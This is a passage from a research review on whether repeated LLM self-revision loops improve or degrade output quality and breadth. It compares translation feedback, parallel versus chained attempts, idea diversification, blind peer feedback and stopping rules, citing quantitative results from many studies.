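Over-editing of good drafts explains only part of the decline in round two. If it were the full explanation, Gemma should have lost the most because its translations were the best, but it lost the least. Mistral started lower and lost 5.5 points, probably because it broke a larger share of good translations, fixed a smaller share of bad ones, or both.

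Shorter feedback reduced the second-round loss to 0.9 points, but its first-round score on this set was also lower, at 79.4 compared with 81.9 for the original feedback, so the final scores were nearly the same. All two-round results rely on xCOMET alone, and human translators might judge the changes differently.

### Failing to act on correct feedback

Bad feedback can't explain every failure. Jiang and colleagues used a program to list every remaining violation, yet many models still failed often. The weakest, Qwen3 1.7B, succeeded only 17.4% of the time.

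The loop stopped as soon as a draft met every constraint, so the success rate could never fall. The experiment therefore tests whether models can keep fixing flaws, but not what happens when a good draft goes through another round.

Many models got stuck repeating earlier drafts. Of the failed runs, 79% to 90%, depending on the type of constraint, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Between 49% and 71% ended with three identical drafts in a row, even though each new prompt contained a precise description of what was still wrong.

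Repetition also predicted failure in later rounds. The researchers looked at word-count tasks that remained unsolved after four revisions and adjusted for factors including each draft's distance from its target. If all of a model's revisions so far had been repeats, its odds of eventually succeeding were about a twentieth of the odds with no repeats. This doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, since a hard task could cause both.

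Jiang and colleagues continued stuck runs with and without the earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt, to test whether this history was keeping the models stuck. Removing it made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to produce a new draft in the next round, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more likely. But final success rose by only 10.8 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and 5.0 points for GLM, to 8.3%. In tests with three other models, removing the history sometimes made repetition worse. A long history can keep a model returning to old drafts, but removing it doesn't enable the model to fix the problem.

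Quality falls when a model keeps changing the text without fixing its remaining flaws, as GPT-4 nearly did when revising the sentence about diabetic mice. A loop that returns the same draft every time wastes effort but doesn't make the draft worse, because both f and b are zero.

### Loops that kept improving

Some systems do improve for several rounds. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), a system diagnosed why plans failed and revised them. Its success rate rose from 81.7% to 85.2%, 88.3% and 90.8% over three rounds. If the revisions broke no valid plans, they fixed 19%, 21% and 21% of the remaining failures, so the fix rate did not drop even though the easy failures should have been fixed first. Gains were largest on hard problems, where more of the first plans had failed.

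Protecting correct answers from revision can be enough to turn a loss into a gain. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to decide when GPT-4 should stop revising, its accuracy on 200 math problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, a gain of four correct answers. Without the key, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round, a net loss of eight. Reitich shows that GPT-4 must have changed at least eight correct answers to wrong ones in that round, and could have changed as many as 17. In practice nobody has the answer key, but a test suite or a rule checker can do a similar job.

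New information can also keep the fix rate up. In *TableSeek*, where each round is another chance to find the right table, Qwen3-30B improved in almost every round up to the seventh. But another search doesn't guarantee steady progress. GLM-Z1's hit rate rose from 6.2% to 20.6% in the first round and reached only 22.5% by the eighth. In *Write, Execute, Refine*, the second revision helped more than the first, so a second round isn't inherently harmful.

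The effect of another round also depends on how much room for improvement remains. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) describes a system that proposes equations for how materials deform. On data from skin, the hardest case, average accuracy rose in every round. On brain tissue, it rose slightly after the first refinement but not after the second. On two kinds of rubber, the results varied too much to show a trend.

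Text without a single correct answer can also go through several rounds of revision without getting worse. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (Park, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B revised its answers to requests with specific requirements, such as a word limit or a required phrase. GPT-4o mini's ratings of their quality rose until about the third feedback loop and then levelled off.

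Several features of Park's system should lower the break rate. It first sent back drafts with structural problems such as repetition, then checked each requirement separately and changed only selected parts of the answer. Park had found that rewriting the whole answer often dropped parts that were already good. The system also gave the model a short summary as feedback, and the judge preferred the revised answer to the draft 65.8% of the time. With the full evaluation text instead, this fell to 51.4%, which fits the translation results on short feedback. However, Park compared only answers whose compliance had improved, so these figures leave out many unsuccessful revisions.

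Quality can also level off because a model stops changing the text much, as with the abstracts in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*. Both rates then approach zero, and further rounds do little good or harm.

These cases differ most clearly in whether the loop has a reliable way to identify what is already good. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier work, likewise concluded that self-correction works well when reliable external feedback is available. A user's request for a change to a long report identifies one missing point, but usually nothing marks the rest as finished. This would explain why research agents could carry out most new requests but undid some of their earlier fixes.

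## Which ways of revising keep more of the breadth?

When a revision replaces a draft, it can discard good points along with bad ones. The simplest way to avoid this is to write several drafts independently and keep every distinct point.

### Three drafts or one revision

Suppose each of three drafts contains a given point with probability 0.4. If the drafts are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, so at least one contains it with probability 0.784. If the drafts always omit the same points, that probability stays at 0.4.

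Three drafts take three calls to a model. So does one round of self-refinement, which needs a draft, a critique and a rewrite, although the rewrite costs a bit more because the model also has to read the first two. If the rewrite adds a share g of the missing points and loses a share b of the existing ones, it matches three independent drafts when

0.4(1 − b) + 0.6g = 0.784

A rewrite that loses none of the draft's points would have to add 64% of the missing ones, and a rewrite that loses 30% of them would have to add 84%. But if the drafts all omit the same points, any rewrite that adds more points than it loses does better.

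Keeping the union has a cost in length and precision. Suppose the reference list has 20 points, and each draft has eight points that match it and four that don't. If the unmatched points are all different, the averages are:

| | Points | Matching points | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 12 | 8 | 40% | 67% |
| Union of three independent drafts | 27.7 | 15.7 | 78% | 57% |
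| Union of three drafts that match the same eight points | 20 | 8 | 40% | 40% |

Real drafts fall between the last two rows. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test in which models looked for 150 known errors. Two reviews by different models together found 85 of them (56.7%). Both reviews caught 35 of those, so the average review found 40% of the errors. Independent reviews with that average would together have found at least 64%. Two reviews by the same model found only 42.7%. Mixing models seems to help, though part of the gain could come from the second model being a better reviewer.

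A second model adds less the more often it agrees with the first. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), different models running the same system to review papers flagged partly different passages, with a three-way overlap of 32%. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports much higher agreement when models decided which papers to include in a literature review (0.864, where 1 is perfect). Those decisions were also not very accurate, so combining them could do little to correct shared mistakes.

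### Parallel attempts against a chain of revisions

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten independent runs that split the same token budget. Within each run, a model could revise its answer and submit it again. The table shows how often at least one submission succeeded, averaged over six models from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

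| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Ten runs did better on every benchmark if we assume that someone can recognise the successful answer. That assumption is reasonable when the points from all the drafts are combined, because nobody has to choose one draft, but it is less reasonable when a single answer is needed.

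The token budget was also an upper limit. A run ended early if a judge found three submissions in a row equivalent, which happened in nearly every HealthBench run. Restarting therefore helps partly because it uses tokens that a stuck run would leave unused.

Newer models gained less from parallel runs. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one, though the test had only 12 problems.

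Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, investigated why chains fall behind. Their models solved mathematics and coding problems either in independent attempts or in chains of up to eight, where each attempt followed from earlier ones. Independent attempts did better for the same number of solutions. The researchers then tested three explanations:

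- Independent attempts benefit from a vote or a selection step at the end. Giving the chains the same step narrowed the gap in some cases but didn't close it.
- Chains have longer prompts. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code to the prompt made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy.
- Chains explore fewer solutions. The average similarity between Gemini 2.5 Flash's coding solutions was 0.88 for independent attempts and 0.96 within chains.

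The third explanation has the best support. In one chain, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions used almost the same faulty argument and gave the same wrong answer. However, models reasoned for less time when they could see an earlier solution, so even with equal numbers of solutions, some of the advantage of independent attempts may come from the extra reasoning.

Good external feedback can remove that advantage. When Gu and colleagues gave the chains error messages from every test, including the hidden ones used for grading, the chains caught up for two of three models. In *ReAPO* (2026), a small model could retry a mathematics problem after a verifier rejected its first answer. Independent attempts did slightly better at very small budgets, but at large budgets they needed about 1.7 times as many responses as the retries to reach the same success rate. *Reasoning without Gold Standards*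 (2026) likewise found that a refinement loop beat the best of ten drafts at producing formal statements that a theorem prover accepted.

Results for research writing are similarly mixed. In the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, merging three independent research plans raised their coverage of the required points from 53.8% to 60.5%. One round of critique then raised it to 63.1%, and a second lowered it to 62.5%. Writing three plans takes more compute than writing one, so the merged and single plans aren't compared at equal compute. The finished reports' score rose from 81.7 to 85.1 after the merge, but was slightly below 85.1 after one or two rounds of critique.

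By contrast, *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025) reports that extending one outline as the model read new papers gave better coverage than merging outlines of separate groups of papers. The test had only five topics, and each step also brought in new evidence, which self-feedback does not.

### Spreading ideas out before refining them

Independent drafts add less breadth if they all start from the same obvious idea. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) tested ways to make them more varied. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote short stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, with 150 outputs for each combination of model, prompt and method.

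An "anchor" here is an earlier output that the model sees and has to differ from. Two of the six methods had no anchors:

- Independent generation uses only the task prompt.
- Semantic direction stratification first asks the model for five broad directions, then generates 30 ideas in each.

In the other four methods, the model generated a first pool of ideas and then a second. Depending on the method, each new idea had to differ from the model's own earlier idea, from that idea and one or two others, or from the same three representative ideas in every call. Ibrahim and colleagues ran each method with a neutral instruction and with one asking the model to stand out from the ideas it was shown or, if it was shown none, from other likely responses.

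The table gives the increase in average embedding distance over independent generation with the neutral instruction.

| Model | Independent, told to stand out | Five directions, told to stand out | Best method with other ideas as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 0.172 | 0.171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.253 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.05 | 0.134 | 0.128 |

For GPT-5.4, the five directions used 1.61 times as many tokens as the baseline, while the best anchored method used 3.71 times as many because it had to write two pools. Generating more ideas from the baseline prompt would have left the average distance about the same, since they would have come from the same distribution.

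Greater diversity didn't come with lower measured quality, though the scores were automatic and no people rated the ideas. The instruction to stand out raised quality scores by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations under independent generation, and the five directions also scored well. The quality score for slogans partly measured diversity, because it penalised phrases that appeared in other slogans, but the main result held without the slogans.

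The anchored methods had one advantage over the five directions, which covered a wide area but left more ideas close together: they were better at keeping each idea away from its nearest neighbour. Using the same three anchors for all calls worked less well, possibly because it pushed every new idea away from the same places. Giving several writers identical feedback might have a similar effect.

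The experiment ended before any refinement, so it supports generating widely but does not show whether the breadth survives refinement. Refinement can reduce that breadth, as in Zhang's experiment, where revision produced more near-duplicate ideas.

### Blind peer feedback

Another way to keep drafts different from one another is to have models comment on each other's first drafts without seeing the revisions. *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 prompts for science-fiction stories of about 300 words. Three copies of Llama 3.2 3B, given different personas, each wrote a story, commented on the other two, and then revised its own using the comments it received.

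GPT-4o scored the stories from 0 to 5 on five criteria. Stories written with blind review averaged 4.00, compared with 3.84 for an open discussion in which writers read each other's changing drafts and 3.54 for a single writer. Nine students gave the blind-review stories similar scores, but they didn't rate stories from the other methods, so their scores can't confirm the ranking.

The study's novelty scores compared stories with 1,003 classic science-fiction novels, not with each other, so they don't show that hiding drafts preserved differences between the writers. Blind review also barely differed from open discussion on this measure. The distance to the most similar passage was 0.441 for blind review and 0.435 for discussion, a gap smaller than the reported uncertainty of either score.

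Open discussion also lacked the explicit reviews that blind review had, so the gain in quality may come from the criticism rather than the secrecy. A fair test would give every writer the same type of criticism, hide the revised drafts from half of them, and measure the distance between stories for the same prompt. Blind review uses about nine times the resources needed to write one story, so it would also be useful to compare it with nine independent stories.

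### Protecting points that are already there

A loop can also keep more of a draft by using feedback to add to a list instead of replacing it. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a single review found 28.3% of known errors with 26.2% precision, while a review with a second pass found 22.7% with 21.0% precision. Keeping the findings from both passes would have prevented any loss of recall, though not of precision.

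The lists still have to be merged. *SWR-Bench* (2025) reports that merging several independent code reviews with one more model call improved the combined score for precision and recall, with the larger gain in recall. This worked with reviews from one model or from several. In the study by Al Azher and colleagues, however, the merging step probably dropped some of the listed points. A safer design would have a program keep every item and the model only mark duplicates, but none of these studies tested it.

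Adding to a prose answer is harder, because the model usually rewrites it. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) describes a loop that checked answers against retrieved documents. Coverage rose by 0.068 after the first pass and by another 0.018 after the second, then levelled off. Precision fell at the first rewrite but no further.

Better evidence supports restricting edits to named passages. In the experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues, the edit plan and separate reviser both reduced break rates. In LongCat's section-by-section editing, one editor first reads the whole report and writes instructions for the others. The average benchmark score was 70.9 before editing and 70.2, 71.3 and 72.2 after one, two and three rounds. A readability score, where 50 means no preference over the unedited draft, rose from 50.4 after the first round to 54.0 after the third. After three rounds, the reports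 had gained some polish without losing measured content, but the differences were small.

There is less evidence that varying prompts or models between rounds keeps more of the breadth. In the paraphrasing experiments, varying them did not stop repetition. The gains in error-finding came from combining separate reviews by different models, not from passing one review between them.

### Keeping the best version and knowing when to stop

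The loop can return an earlier version if a later one is worse. McFadyen and colleagues found that without feedback on correctness, models often reached a good answer on HealthBench and then moved away from it. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, combined this idea with a stopping rule. Their loop always keeps the best version so far, with a score x between 0 and 1. If a perfect score is worth β dollars and another round costs c, the rule is to stop when

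β × expected gain in x ≤ c

The stopping rule depends on the assumption that the expected gain from another round shrinks as the best score rises. Since the best score can't fall, a round that isn't worth its cost now won't be worth it later. The loop can therefore stop once the score reaches a single threshold. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a round cost about one cent. If a perfect answer were worth a dollar, the loop would stop once the expected gain in score was 0.01 or less.

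Hammar and colleagues tested the rule on 50 coding tasks with three models and four values of β. In all 12 combinations, it balanced score and cost better than stopping after any fixed number of rounds from one to six. But the score came from running the code and measuring its time and memory use. An essay would need a judge instead, and Xu and colleagues showed that selecting by a model's own score favours outputs that the model overrates. The highest-scoring version could also be a polished one with fewer points, unless the score includes coverage.

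A rule that takes less work is to stop when the edits become small. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* proposes stopping after two small edits in a row, which is also its test for whether an abstract has approximately settled. The study didn't compare this rule with others, and only ten of its abstracts have quality scores.

Small edits show that a text is stable, but it may still be bad or incomplete. A list that loses five of its 12 points in the first round and then stays the same will pass the test. So will many of the stuck runs in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, even though their drafts still broke the rules. In a 10,000-word report of about 60,000 characters, a revision could delete nearly 200 words, enough for a whole argument, and still stay under the test's edit-distance limit of 0.02.

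### Which designs have been tested for both quality and diversity?

| Design | Quality | Breadth or coverage | Output diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the union of independent lists | Precision, in reviews | Yes | No |
| Choose broad directions before generating | Automatic scores | No | Yes |
| Blind peer feedback | Model judge | No | No |
| Restrict edits to named passages | Automatic scores | Yes | No |
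| Vary prompts or models between rounds | No | No | No |
| Keep the best version and stop at a threshold | Code tests | No | No |
| Stop when edits become small | Ten abstracts | No | No |

Only the second design has scores for both quality and output diversity, and it involves no revision. Among methods that revise ideas, the one tested by Maier and colleagues, in which a model asked questions and people did the rewriting, had the best results on both. None of these experiments combined independent drafts, a protected list of points and local edits, so that combination remains a proposal.
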